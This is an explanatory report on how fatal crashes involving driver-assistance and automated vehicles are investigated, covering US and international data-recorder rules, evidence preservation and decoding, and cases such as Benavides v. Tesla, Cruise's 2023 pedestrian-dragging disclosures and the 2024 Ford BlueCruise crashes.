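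For decades, Finland has sent a regional team to investigate every fatal road crash, whatever type of vehicle was involved. A team typically includes a police officer, a doctor, a vehicle engineer, a road engineer and a psychologist, and it takes no position on guilt or compensation. Finland can do this partly because it has only about 200 road deaths a year. The United States would need around 200 times as many investigations to match it, but it could spend far less by applying the rule only to fatal crashes involving automation. Finnish teams go to the scene without needing to know whether a car was driving itself, so they would have attended both of the crashes that Ford missed.

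## Deciding what an automated vehicle must record

Investigators can use only the data that a car stored or transmitted, and its manufacturer settled what that would be years before the crash. For airliners, regulators make that choice. A car also has no single equivalent of the flight recorders. Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues (2024), in *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI*, point out that the evidence often sits in several devices around the vehicle, and that investigators may need the manufacturer's help to extract it and special software to read it. Five kinds of record matter most:

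| Record | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Event data recorder (EDR), the function, usually in the airbag module, that saves a few seconds of data around a crash | Speed, braking and accelerator or throttle position just before impact | Whether a person or software was driving |
| Data from the modules that run a Level 2 system | Whether the system was on, what warnings it gave and whether it had a fault | Anything the manufacturer chose not to store |
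| Data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) | When the automation was on, when it asked for a takeover and when the driver overrode it | Why the automation steered or braked as it did |
| Telematics | That a crash happened, and when and where, even if fire destroys the car | The detail of the last seconds, unless the manufacturer designed the car to send it |
| Log, the time-stamped record an ADS keeps of its sensor inputs, interpretations, plans and commands | What the sensors picked up, what the software took it to be and what it then did | Why the software misread what the sensors picked up |

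Suppose a car hits a stopped lorry on a motorway at 70 mph, and its EDR shows a steady speed and no braking. Either a distracted driver or a cruise control that failed to react to the lorry could have produced that trace. Data from the Level 2 modules might show which it was, if the modules kept it. In the two Ford crashes, investigators needed the company's help to find this out. Investigators would need something closer to a full log to tell whether the car had detected the lorry, and no US rule requires a Level 2 car to keep one.

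### The US rule for event data recorders

NHTSA's 2006 rule for EDRs, Part 563, leaves them optional but specifies what they must store and requires manufacturers that fit them to make a download tool commercially available. In 2012 NHTSA proposed requiring EDRs in cars, but it dropped the proposal in 2019 because almost every new car already had one. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) reports that 99.5% of 2021 models with a loaded weight of up to 8,500 lb had an EDR. The rule exempts heavier vehicles, and one member of the public warned the agency that these include some new electric cars.

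An EDR continuously overwrites a short buffer in temporary memory. If the car's speed changes by 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, or an airbag fires, the unit copies the buffer to permanent memory. A capacitor supplies power in case the crash has cut off the battery. The unit can store two impacts from one crash, and it locks the data from any impact that fired an airbag to prevent overwriting.

Seven data elements cover the seconds before a crash. Every EDR must store the speed, the position of the engine throttle or accelerator pedal, and whether the brake was on. The rule covers the other four (engine speed, steering input, anti-lock brake activity and stability control activity) only if the unit records them. None of the seven concerns automation. The throttle reading can be ambiguous, because in a car with an electronic throttle its position does not always match the pedal's. A recorder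 that stores only the throttle position may not show whether the driver's foot or the cruise control was holding the speed.

In December 2024 NHTSA lengthened the recording from 5 seconds to 20 and raised the sampling rate from twice a second (2 Hz) to ten times (10 Hz). A car at 70 mph covers about 103 feet a second, so the change has these effects:

| At 70 mph | 5 seconds at 2 Hz | 20 seconds at 10 Hz |
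|---|---|---|
| Distance covered during the recording | 513 ft (156 m) | 2,053 ft (626 m) |
| Distance between samples | 51 ft (16 m) | 10 ft (3 m) |
| Samples of each element, including one at impact | 11 | 201 |
| Samples of all seven elements | 77 | 1,407 |

At the old sampling rate, a driver could press and release the brake between two samples, and the recorder would miss it. The new rate makes that much less likely, but the timing is still imprecise. The rule allows the sample labelled one second before impact to come from any moment between 1.1 seconds before impact and the impact, during which a car can cover 113 feet. The data elements are also not synchronised with each other, so an investigator cannot always tell whether the driver steered before braking.

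### Why 20 seconds

Congress ordered the change in a 2015 law, the FAST Act, which told NHTSA to study how long a recording investigators need. Researchers at Virginia Tech first looked at recordings from real crashes. The five-second record missed the start of the driver's steering in 80% of rear-end crashes, 64% of intersection crashes and 88% of crashes where the car left the road. They then used studies that had filmed and measured ordinary driving for long periods to calculate how long a recording must be to cover the driver's actions in 90% of cases. They got 6 seconds for drifting out of a lane, 12.3 for rear-end crashes and up to 18.6 for intersections. The 20-second figure therefore depends mainly on intersections, where investigators may want to know whether a driver slowed for a stop sign well before the impact.

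Manufacturers disputed the need for longer recordings. General Motors already recorded eight seconds on its newest units and thought that more than enough. SAE International's committee on recorders objected that the researchers had measured drivers' behaviour rather than the causes of crashes, and had used older cars that lacked features such as automatic braking. NHTSA replied that Congress had asked about causes and that drivers' actions are often the cause.

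SAE's complaint about older cars applies more strongly to automated ones, where a different sort of evidence may matter. The NTSB wants driver monitoring systems to warn about many short glances away from the road over a prolonged period. Neither 5 nor 20 seconds of data would show such a pattern. A 20-second recording also doesn't cover the full 30 seconds before a crash that NHTSA's Standing General Order considers, so a company relying on the EDR alone could not tell whether it had to report the crash, even if the recorder stored the automation's status.

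### The delay to 2031

The longer recordings were due in cars built from September 2027. In May 2026, NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) delayed this by a year and added a phase-in. A quarter of each manufacturer's EDR-equipped cars built in the year from 1 September 2028 must comply, rising to half the next year and three-quarters the year after. All must comply from 1 September 2031, though small manufacturers have until 2032, and companies that alter vehicles or build them in stages have until 2033.

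Manufacturers had asked for the delay because the EDR shares its memory, processor and reserve power with the system that fires the airbags. A longer recording takes longer to save, so some units need a larger capacitor, which can require a new circuit board and housing, and perhaps new crash tests. Suppliers said they finish the software 18 months before production starts. NHTSA accepted that redesigning units halfway through a model's life would waste money, and estimated that the delay will save the industry between $35.5 million and $89.8 million.

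The upgrade's estimated cost per car is small. NHTSA estimated 87 cents where new software is enough and $2.20 where the hardware must change. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade group, estimated $5.40 a car, plus $8.4 million per manufacturer for development. The two disagree partly about how much data to count. The seven required and optional elements need only about 1,330 extra bytes per event. GM records 46 elements before a crash and prefers to sample them all at one rate, which would raise its total from 720 to 8,260 bytes.

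NHTSA answered that GM need not extend the recording of elements the rule doesn't cover, and that a manufacturer short of memory could stop recording them. On some 2021 models, these voluntary elements include the status of adaptive cruise control, automatic emergency braking and lane departure warning. The carmakers' group had warned that some companies might drop this kind of data to make room for a longer record of speed and braking. That would leave investigators of automated cars worse off.

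The group also warned that some manufacturers might switch their EDRs off until they could comply, which is legal because the recorders are voluntary. In 2024 NHTSA said it did not share that concern, rejected a phase-in and noted that manufacturers meet much shorter deadlines in Europe and Japan. In 2026 it cited the possible loss of recorders as a reason for the phase-in. NHTSA had left manufacturers with this bargaining power by dropping the mandate in 2019. They could not make the same threat in Europe, where every new car has needed an EDR since July 2024.

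Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, opposed the delay and said it would push full compliance to more than a decade after Congress's deadline. When NHTSA first proposed the longer recording, the NTSB thought one year of lead time was reasonable. NHTSA measured the cost but could not estimate how many lives better data would save. Its argument for some extra time is plausible, since the hardware is hard to change partway through a model's production run, but its argument for waiting until 2031 is weaker because it says many newer units already have enough memory and power.

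### What the NTSB wants Level 2 cars to record

Neither the 2024 rule nor the delay adds any data about automation. NHTSA said that this lay outside what Congress had asked for and that it might return to the subject. In April 2026, after the Ford investigations, the NTSB asked it to do so. Recommendation H-26-3, which replaces requests from 2017, would amend Part 563 so that every new passenger car capable of Level 2 driving records at least:

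- whether the systems were available
- whether they were engaged, and whether the car refused an attempt to activate them
- the alerts they gave the driver
- faults in automatic emergency braking, forward collision warning, driver monitoring, lane departure prevention, lane centring and the partial automation itself, plus "any other systems deemed necessary"

With these items, an investigator could establish from the car's data alone that the system was on, that it had warned the driver and that nothing had broken. Refused activations matter because a driver may believe the car is steering itself when the system never turned on. The list omits the objects the car detected and where the driver was looking, so it would not show whether the software had detected a stopped vehicle and failed to respond. The listed items need little storage because an on/off status takes far less memory than a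 picture, and some manufacturers already save several such items.

UN rules are moving in the same direction. A UN expert group on recorders is drafting new requirements for EDRs, and the *EDR/DSSAD informal group status report to GRVA* on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks the UN's vehicle rules, lists the next stage for March 2027. Among other elements, the group is discussing data from Level 2 systems and from warnings about drowsy or distracted drivers. But the proposed timetable is slow and would require countries to keep accepting some older approvals until September 2033.

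China will introduce rules on data recording sooner, in its mandatory standard for combined driver assistance, the Chinese term for Level 2. AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026) reports that the standard takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### Recorders for automated driving systems

At Level 3 and above, control can pass back and forth between a person and the car, and a court or an investigator will want to know who had it. A DSSAD stores time-stamped flags that mark these changes, whereas an EDR stores a series of measurements around a crash. GlobalAutoRegs' *Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* notes that the UN project to define the device paid particular attention to liability. The main standards compare as follows, with Part 563 at the end for contrast:

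| Rule or standard | Vehicles | What it requires | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | Cars with automated lane keeping (Level 3) | A DSSAD | Binding in countries that apply it |
| UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26 | Vehicles with an ADS | A DSSAD holding safety-relevant data | Adopted 24 June 2026 |
| IEEE 1616.1 | Levels 3 to 5 | A DSSAD with defined data elements, storage and users | Voluntary, 2023 |
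| China's GB 44497-2024 | Vehicles with automated driving | A DSSAD | Mandatory since 1 January 2026 |
| US Part 563 | Light vehicles that have an EDR | Crash data only, nothing on automation | In force, longer recordings from 2028 |

IEEE (2023), the engineering body that issued 1616.1, also defines how different groups of users may use the data. *China drafts new safety standards for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports that China's draft safety standard for Level 3 and 4 systems required a recorder meeting GB 44497. TechNode says the final version of the safety standard takes effect on 1 July 2027.

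The United States has no DSSAD requirement. An IEEE group on vehicle technology urged NHTSA to adopt 1616.1 and cancel the EDR delay, arguing that the device would be a "Scientific Witness" able to distinguish human from machine driving. NHTSA refused because adopting the standard would need a separate rulemaking. It added that it would have to start a rulemaking if the United States voted for a global regulation on the subject. The UN forum adopted the global regulation on automated driving five weeks later, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Starting a rulemaking would not oblige NHTSA to adopt the UN's text. The IEEE standard would not have helped in the Ford crashes because it does not cover Level 2.

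Flags are also of little use to an investigator when the car had nobody in it. Omeiza, Webb and colleagues (2021), in *Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, describe a case that the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, uses to illustrate this. A girl called Molly is crossing a road alone when an empty self-driving car hits her, and no one sees it happen. Investigators already know that the automation was driving, so they need a record of what the car observed and which road rules and signs it acted on.

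SAE International's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021) starts from the same problem, that the ADS could be the only source of information about a crash, and defines a common format for the data it should save when a crash occurs. The new UN rules also require more than flags. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the expert group agreed in the final months of drafting to require visual images from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after.

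### The ethical black box

A group led by the roboticist Alan Winfield has proposed a recorder that would also store a robot's decisions, and has tested the idea in a staged accident. The group calls the device an ethical black box because it considers it irresponsible to deploy robots without one. It focuses mainly on social robots, which it defines as robots that work among people, including autonomous vehicles.

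*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) contains a draft standard for a robot's data recorder. One record identifies the robot, its manufacturer and a responsible person, and a second gives the number of records stored and the dates they span. The rest are robot data records, and once the memory is full, each new one replaces the oldest. They can hold sensor readings, camera frames, sound, battery level and network status. For each motor, they can hold both the commanded position and the actual position, as a flight data recorder does for an aircraft's controls.

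The draft's decision field holds a four-character code followed by text giving the reason. A robot that stops because its battery is low could store a code for stopping and the words "battery low". This format suits software that follows explicit rules, but a neural network that turns camera images into steering commands doesn't produce a written reason to store, and a second program that composed one might get it wrong. The decision field is optional, as are all the sensor and motor fields, so a robot could comply with the draft and still give investigators almost no data.

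Data may flow only from the robot to the recorder, so that the recorder cannot affect what the robot does. Each record ends with a checksum, a short code calculated from the contents, which reveals accidental damage. The draft specifies a non-cryptographic checksum, so someone who altered a record on purpose could calculate a new one to match.

The first case the group worked through, in the 2020 paper by Winfield and colleagues, was imaginary. An elderly woman, Rose, falls in her kitchen, and her assistance robot fails to raise the alarm. The robot's recorder shows that it had been losing its connection to the home's network, that its sensors were producing errors, and that it had asked aloud for help with the connection, which Rose probably did not understand. An interview reveals that a cleaner had been wiping the robot with disinfectant, which had almost certainly damaged the sensors.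 Because Winfield and colleagues invented both the accident and the evidence, the case explains the method but cannot test it.

*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes an accident staged at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory in February 2024. A volunteer playing a warehouse worker wore a powered exoskeleton that helps its user to lift. He scuffled with a colleague, who fell and hurt his back. Later, working alone against his manager's advice, he dropped a box on his face when the organisers cut the exoskeleton's power. Other volunteers played witnesses and knew only their own parts. Two investigators, who had been told only what type of robot was involved, examined the scene, interviewed everyone and then read the log.

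The box stored 12 values once a second. Six covered the position, torque and temperature of the two elbows, and six covered the muscle sensors and the resulting motor commands. At the time of the second accident every value dropped to zero, and the investigators concluded with high confidence that the power had failed. They were much less sure about the scuffle. The log showed no arm movement, which suggested that the worker had not pushed his colleague, but a fault that day had stopped the box from recording the muscle sensor readings.

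It later emerged that a row of zeros could also mean that the recorder had failed, so the group recommended a "heartbeat", a regular entry confirming that the robot is powered up and working. The investigators also found the log hard to understand and wanted software to plot or replay it. They thought they should perhaps have read it before the interviews, to ask better questions, but they worried that data can be persuasive even when it is incomplete.

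The trial exposed practical faults that a written standard might have missed, but it is weak evidence that the box improves investigations. One team investigated a single event in a day, and no second team did so without the log for comparison. The lead investigator, Carl Macrae, had co-written the 2020 paper that set out the method. The data went by Bluetooth to a laptop, so the trial did not test whether a recorder would survive an accident. The box recorded 12 values a second, a tiny fraction of what an automated car processes.

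### Triggers, storage and privacy

An EDR saves data only if the crash is hard enough. A car that hits a pedestrian may barely slow down, so the recorder can miss some of the crashes that matter most. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, suggested that automatic emergency braking should also trigger a recording. NHTSA left this for a future rule. The UN group has proposed it for cars, along with a trigger for collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R160*.

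OICA and CLEPA, the international associations of carmakers and parts suppliers, argue in *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026) that sudden deceleration is too sensitive a trigger for lorries and buses if the recorder must keep its data for several months. Drivers brake hard quite often, and each false alarm takes up memory. No crash trigger would record an incident without a collision, and the Waymo school-bus case in Austin appears to have been one.

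Continuous recording avoids the problem, and for simple measurements it would need very little space. NHTSA's estimates allow about one byte per sample. At that rate, a car storing all seven elements ten times a second would use 6.3 megabytes in 25 hours, roughly what an older flight data recorder holds. Images need far more. If a compressed picture takes 200 kilobytes and a camera stores ten a second, each camera would need 28 megabytes for 14 seconds around a crash, but 180 gigabytes for 25 hours. It therefore makes sense to record speeds, controls and the status of the automation continuously, and to save images only around a trigger.

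Storing the software's interpretation instead of the image would save most of that space, because a line of text can record that the car detected a cyclist 40 metres ahead. But if the software missed the cyclist, the record would look the same as one from an empty road. Investigators need the image to find the error and the interpretation to locate it in the software.

The data must also survive the crash. Part 563 requires an EDR to keep its data through NHTSA's frontal and side crash tests, which are milder than many motorway crashes and involve no fire. In February 2026 the UN group had still not settled whether to require fire-resistant storage, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026). A longer recording is of little use if the crash destroys it. A 2007 Ford could record more than 20 seconds in its engine control module, but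 that module had no reserve power and did not meet the crash standard. Ford later moved the function to the airbag module and recorded five seconds. Sending a copy of the key data by telematics would protect it from fire more cheaply than fire-resistant storage, provided the car still had a signal.

Privacy conflicts with several of these choices. The UN's EDR regulation, as published in the EU's legal database, EUR-Lex, leaves the vehicle's identification number, its location, information about the driver, and the date and time of the event out of the recording. These omissions make a recording harder to tie to a person, but also harder to match with phone records or traffic camera footage. A DSSAD needs to record the time, because a flag showing whether the driver or the system was in control is useless without it.

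In the United States, the Driver Privacy Act of 2015 makes EDR data the property of the car's owner or lessee. Anyone else needs consent, a court order or another listed exception, such as safety research that does not identify the owner. NHTSA relied on these protections when it rejected the complaint that recording 20 seconds would capture too much of a driver's behaviour. That is reasonable for speed and braking data, but camera images also show passers-by, whose privacy the owner's consent does not protect. Saving a few seconds around a crash exposes far fewer of them than filming every journey.

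## Securing the data and getting it decoded

Even if a car records everything an investigator needs, the data can be lost afterwards in a tow yard, a repair shop or a company's data centre. An airline must remove the flight recorder after an accident and keep its data. After a road crash, the wreck may soon pass to an insurer or a scrapyard, and some of the data may exist only on the manufacturer's servers.

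### From the wreck to a readable file

Investigators first try to keep the car's computers as the crash left them. If the car is off, it should stay off, because starting a computer can trigger updates and other automatic processes that overwrite stored data. If it is still running, cutting the power may lose unsaved data, so investigators need the manufacturer's advice on how to shut it down. They should also break the car's wireless connection, for example by putting a removed module in a shielded bag, so that it cannot receive an update or a command to delete files. Nobody should drive the car, because if the crash was too light to fire an airbag, another impact could overwrite the EDR's record of it.

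Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies automated vehicle safety, gave similar advice about Teslas in Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025). He said nobody should touch the computer after a serious crash. A small memory card behind the dashboard can hold data going back to the day the owner bought the car, but the data is in a proprietary format and is very hard to extract.

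Investigators also need to stop the company from deleting its own copy. In a letter called a preservation demand, they identify the vehicle, the time of the crash and the kinds of data they want, and tell the company to suspend routine deletion and remote changes to the car. In US civil cases, a company that expects a lawsuit must keep relevant evidence even without such a letter, but the letter makes it hard for the company to claim ignorance later. Owners of nearby security cameras should get a letter too, since many systems overwrite footage within days or weeks.

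Next, an examiner makes a forensic image, a copy of every bit on a storage chip, including the space the computer lists as empty. Deleting a file often removes only the record of its location. The contents stay on the chip until something overwrites them, but an ordinary copy would miss them.

The examiner proves that the image matches the original by calculating a hash of each, a long number derived from the contents. Changing a single bit produces a different hash. Unlike the checksum in the ethical black box, a cryptographic hash is practically impossible to forge. But a hash cannot reveal a change made before anyone calculated it, so for that period investigators depend on the chain of custody, a written record of who held the evidence, when, and what they did to it.

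Outside investigators most often need the manufacturer's help with decoding. The commercial download tool reads a typical US car's EDR, but data about the automation is usually in a proprietary format, as it was in the two Ford crashes. If the company decodes the data, investigators can keep the original file and its hash, watch the work and note the software version, so that someone else can repeat the decoding. They can then check the result against evidence the company never controlled, such as tyre marks, phone records and camera footage.

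| Step | Who can do it | Is the manufacturer needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate the car and its modules | Police or federal investigators, then whoever holds the wreck | For advice, if the car is still running |
| Stop deletion and remote changes | The NTSB or NHTSA through their legal powers, police with a warrant, lawyers by letter and then through a court | Yes, for anything on its servers |
| Make a forensic image | An examiner with lawful access to the hardware | Sometimes, if the storage is encrypted |
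| Calculate and compare hashes | Anyone with the image | No |
| Record custody | Everyone who handles the evidence | Only for what it handles itself |
| Decode the EDR | A trained user of the commercial tool | Usually not |
| Decode data about the automation | The manufacturer, or occasionally an outside specialist | Usually |
| Compare with outside evidence | Any investigator | No |

### Benavides v. Tesla

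On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system. He dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car passed a stop sign at about 62 mph, left the end of the road and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, as they stood beside the SUV.

Thadani and Siddiqui, in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*, used court records to trace the evidence. The car immediately sent Tesla a "collision snapshot", which included what its cameras had detected. After Tesla's server confirmed receipt, the car marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas normally did. An Autopilot manager later testified that someone at Tesla had probably deleted the server's copy too. He thought the file had most likely been deleted in a large batch rather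 than singled out.

Corporal David Riso of the Florida Highway Patrol removed the Autopilot computer from the wreck. In June, he took it to a Tesla service centre for a meeting that a Tesla lawyer had arranged, and a technician there told him the data was corrupted. *Paint It Black* (Kushner, 2026) reports that the technician normally handled damaged batteries, had no forensic training and took no steps to protect the data. He later swore that he had never switched the computer on. Tesla withdrew that account after finding evidence against it, and acknowledged that the computer had transmitted data during the visit. Alan Moore, a forensic engineer who testified for the plaintiffs, said that connecting the computers had started to overwrite their contents.

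Riso closed his case without the snapshot. When the victims' families sued, Tesla's lawyers told them in writing that the data Tesla had received did not include one. In 2024 the plaintiffs recovered the computer from the Highway Patrol, which had kept it for five years. Tesla proposed switching it on to see what it held. The plaintiffs' expert, a hacker known as greentheonly, objected that switching it on was how he would destroy evidence if he wanted to.

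The judge ordered Tesla to cooperate, and the two sides agreed on terms. That October, greentheonly took five hours to extract the contents directly from the chips, with Tesla's representatives present. Jason Lewis, a former Secret Service cybersecurity specialist, verified each step and made four forensic copies for the parties. Within minutes of opening one, greentheonly found the data marked for deletion and a record that Tesla had received the snapshot.

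He used this to build a video of what the car had detected. It had identified a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away, or 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before impact at 62 mph. Kushner reports that the car gave no forward collision warning and did not brake. Tesla argued that McGee's foot on the accelerator had overridden the cruise control and disabled the automatic braking. The plaintiffs used the video to argue that the car had detected the danger and failed to warn the driver, while Tesla used it to argue that an attentive driver would have had time to react.

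Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, called the company's handling of the data "clumsy" but denied any impropriety. Tesla told the court that the data had been on its servers all along, which is hard to reconcile with its manager's testimony. Judge Beth Bloom did not find enough evidence that Tesla had withheld the data intentionally, but she made the company pay what the plaintiffs had spent on recovering it. Intent matters because federal courts must find that a party meant to deprive its opponent of lost electronic evidence before they may tell jurors to presume the evidence was unfavourable to that party.

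In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the jury awarded $19.5 million to Benavides's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026 Bloom refused to set the verdict aside, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court in July to reverse the judgment or cut the punitive award. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case tracker, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), listed the appeal as pending that month.

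The snapshot survived because the police kept the hardware and nothing had yet overwritten the deleted file. The same method may fail on newer cars. Greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened access and that he could not extract the data from a similar crash today. Missing data also does not always mean that a company deleted it. In a lawsuit over a 2021 crash near Houston, the plaintiffs' lawyers alleged that Tesla had probably deleted Autopilot data, then found during the exchange of evidence that it had not.

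### What Cruise showed its regulators

In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan struck a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Then, without detecting that she was underneath, it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. The data survived, and Cruise could read it within hours.

The most detailed account comes from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise and its owner, General Motors, hired to examine the company's dealings with officials. According to a footnote in the firm's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a state regulator, police let the company take the car back to its own premises instead of impounding it, and in return got a 14-second video that ended before the dragging. Cruise then had sole control of the car and its logs.

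The full video, 45 seconds from nine cameras, became available at 2:14 a.m. By 3:45, an engineer had worked out from other data that the car had moved with the woman beneath it. Staff received a link to the full video at 6:28. More than 100 employees had heard about the dragging before Cruise began briefing officials that morning. Cruise planned to play the full video and answer questions, but not to bring up the dragging.

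| Audience | What Cruise showed or sent | Did Cruise point out the dragging? |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists | A 21-second clip that left out the dragging, and a statement that the car had stopped immediately | No |
| Police, fire and transport officials in San Francisco | The full video on 3 October, according to Cruise's staff | Yes, according to Cruise's staff |
| NHTSA | A video that failed before the dragging, then the full file that afternoon | Not in the meeting or the first two written reports |
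| California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Disputed on 3 October; the full file on 13 October | Not on 3 October |
| California Public Utilities Commission | Disputed on 3 October; a video on 19 October | Not on 3 October |

Cruise's staff mostly recalled playing the full video for the DMV over a poor connection, but DMV officials said the footage ended when the car first stopped. A forensic check of the presenter's computer could not establish which version he had played. Sending each agency the file and its hash at the time would have prevented that dispute. When the DMV later asked for the nine camera views, Cruise first showed a six-camera version that left out the low front views, where the dragging was clearest. It uploaded the full video after officials objected.

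In a filing by the California Public Utilities Commission (2023), a commission official declared under penalty of perjury that on 3 October Cruise had neither disclosed the dragging nor offered a video. Cruise's staff said they had offered to show one and the commission had declined.

Outside evidence could have exposed the omission. A contractor's photographs showed a trail of blood, and a Cruise engineer pointed out that anyone could compare video from before the impact with social media footage of where the car ended up and infer the movement. But Cruise held the photographs, and the clip it gave journalists drew attention to the Nissan.

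Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors. It blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but said the evidence did not establish that Cruise had intended to mislead them. It did not interview the regulators. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) noted that the report, written for both companies, covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not cover General Motors' own.

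In November 2024 Cruise admitted giving NHTSA a false record with intent to "impede, obstruct, or influence" the investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. A paralegal who said he did not know about the dragging had drafted the record, a written report due within a day of the crash, and two lawyers and a communications director were responsible for reviewing the draft. NHTSA already had the full video when Cruise filed the report, but the form required a description of what happened after the crash, and sending a video did not excuse leaving that out.

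Cruise paid a $500,000 criminal fine under a three-year agreement that lets prosecutors revive the charge if the company breaks the terms. NHTSA's *Consent Order*, signed in September 2024, had already imposed a $1.5 million civil penalty for the incomplete reports. The utilities commission fined Cruise $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days that the company withheld information (Claims Journal, 2024). The three penalties came to about $2.1 million. The DMV acted sooner. On 24 October 2023 it suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without drivers, which probably cost the company more than the penalties did.

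### The fire in Spring, Texas

A demand to preserve data cannot help when the crash destroys the device that stores it. On 17 April 2021 a Tesla Model S left a residential road near Spring, Texas, about 550 feet from where its trip began, hit a tree and burned. Both occupants died. The NTSB (2021) reported that the fire had destroyed the car's data storage device and damaged the restraint control module, the airbag unit that can record crash data. Investigators sent the module to the NTSB's recorder laboratory.

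Investigators also looked for evidence outside the car. The owner's home security cameras had filmed him getting into the driver's seat and the car pulling away. The NTSB then tested a similar car on the same road and found that Traffic Aware Cruise Control, which manages speed, could be engaged there, but Autosteer, which Autopilot also needs, could not. This made it unlikely that Autopilot had been steering, but neither the cameras nor the test could show what the driver did in the last seconds. The board's final report, in 2023, attributed the crash to excessive speed and loss of control by a driver impaired by alcohol and sedating antihistamines.

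### The accelerator in Katy, Texas

On 19 June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 drove straight through a junction where the road ended in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house at more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone. Martha Avila, 76, died inside the house. The driver told police he had been using Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's more advanced Level 2 system. Elon Musk publicly said the allegation "makes no sense", and Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator to 100%.

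Kushner had reported Tesla's reading by 1 July, two weeks before the NTSB published anything. The board had removed Tesla as a party to another investigation in 2018 for releasing crash information, but it listed the company as a party to the Katy investigation. On 15 July the NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) gave the same accelerator figure, based on data recovered from the car. It also confirmed that the driver had engaged the system before overriding it, so his statement to police was at least partly right.

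The NTSB, which has no stake in Tesla's liability, confirmed the 100% pedal figure. It also added evidence that Tesla did not control, security footage of the car's path through the junction and into the house. An outside camera cannot show a pedal's position, so the figure still depends on the car's own data. The board has not said who decoded that data or whether anyone checked the result without Tesla's software. The finding is stronger than Tesla's statement alone, but it may not be a fully independent measurement.

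The preliminary report leaves the probable cause open. It does not explain why the driver pressed the accelerator, whether he meant to brake, how long he held the pedal down, or what warnings the car gave. The headline of an Associated Press story, *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother’s living room* (Condon, 2026), said that a human had been steering. The NTSB reported only that the driver had overridden the system with the accelerator, not who or what was steering as the car went straight on. It also has not said whether the car should have limited its speed or braked when the driver demanded full power towards the end of a residential street. Tesla also relied on the driver's use of the accelerator in the Benavides case, and the jury still assigned the company a third of the responsibility. NHTSA has opened its own special crash investigation in Katy.

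## Rebuilding the sequence of events from the records

Once the data is readable, investigators have to combine files that cover different periods, have different sampling rates and use clocks that don't match. The two Ford crashes of 2024 show how this works, because each car had several recorders and the NTSB published much of the data.

Both cars were 2022 Mustang Mach-Es running BlueCruise in its hands-free mode. In San Antonio, at 9:48 p.m. on 24 February, the Ford was travelling at 74.7 mph in the centre lane of Interstate 10 when it hit a stationary Honda CR-V, killing the Honda's driver. In Philadelphia, at 3:16 a.m. on 3 March, the Ford was travelling at 72.4 mph in the left lane of Interstate 95, in a work zone with a 45 mph limit. It hit a stopped Hyundai Elantra and pushed it into a Toyota Prius that had broken down. The Elantra's driver had stopped to help, and he and the Prius's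 driver died. The NTSB found that a Hyundai Genesis had swerved around the two stopped cars moments before the crash.

### What each car recorded

| Source | Contents | Designed coverage | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airbag module (EDR) | Speed, pedals, steering, seat belt, status of automatic braking | 5 seconds before the crash; speed and pedals at 5 Hz, steering at 10 Hz | Recorded | Recorded |
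| Driver-monitoring module | Where the driver was looking, whether the system rated the driver attentive, one image | 5 seconds before and 1 second after, at 5 Hz; image 2 seconds before | Recorded | Recorded |
| BlueCruise module | Vehicle detected ahead, warnings, braking requests | 2 seconds before and 3.8 after, at 5 Hz | Nothing | Recorded, but the last 2.8 seconds were invalid |
| Forward camera images, saved by the BlueCruise module | Six images of 120 by 160 pixels | One a second, from 2 seconds before to 3 after | Nothing | Recorded |
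| Telematic One | Speed, location, BlueCruise status | Once a second on mapped motorways | Ended 5 minutes 30 seconds before the crash | None of the trip |
| Telematic Two | Gaze on or off the road, distraction alerts | A message when one of these changes | Ended 6 seconds before the crash | Ended 23 seconds before the crash |

Ford runs the two telematics programmes to evaluate BlueCruise, not to detect crashes. None of the sources recorded whether Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control, an optional feature that adjusts the car's speed to the posted limit, was on or what limit the car had detected. Only the BlueCruise module stored forward collision warnings, so investigators could not tell from the San Antonio data whether the car had tried to give one.

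### Lining up the clocks

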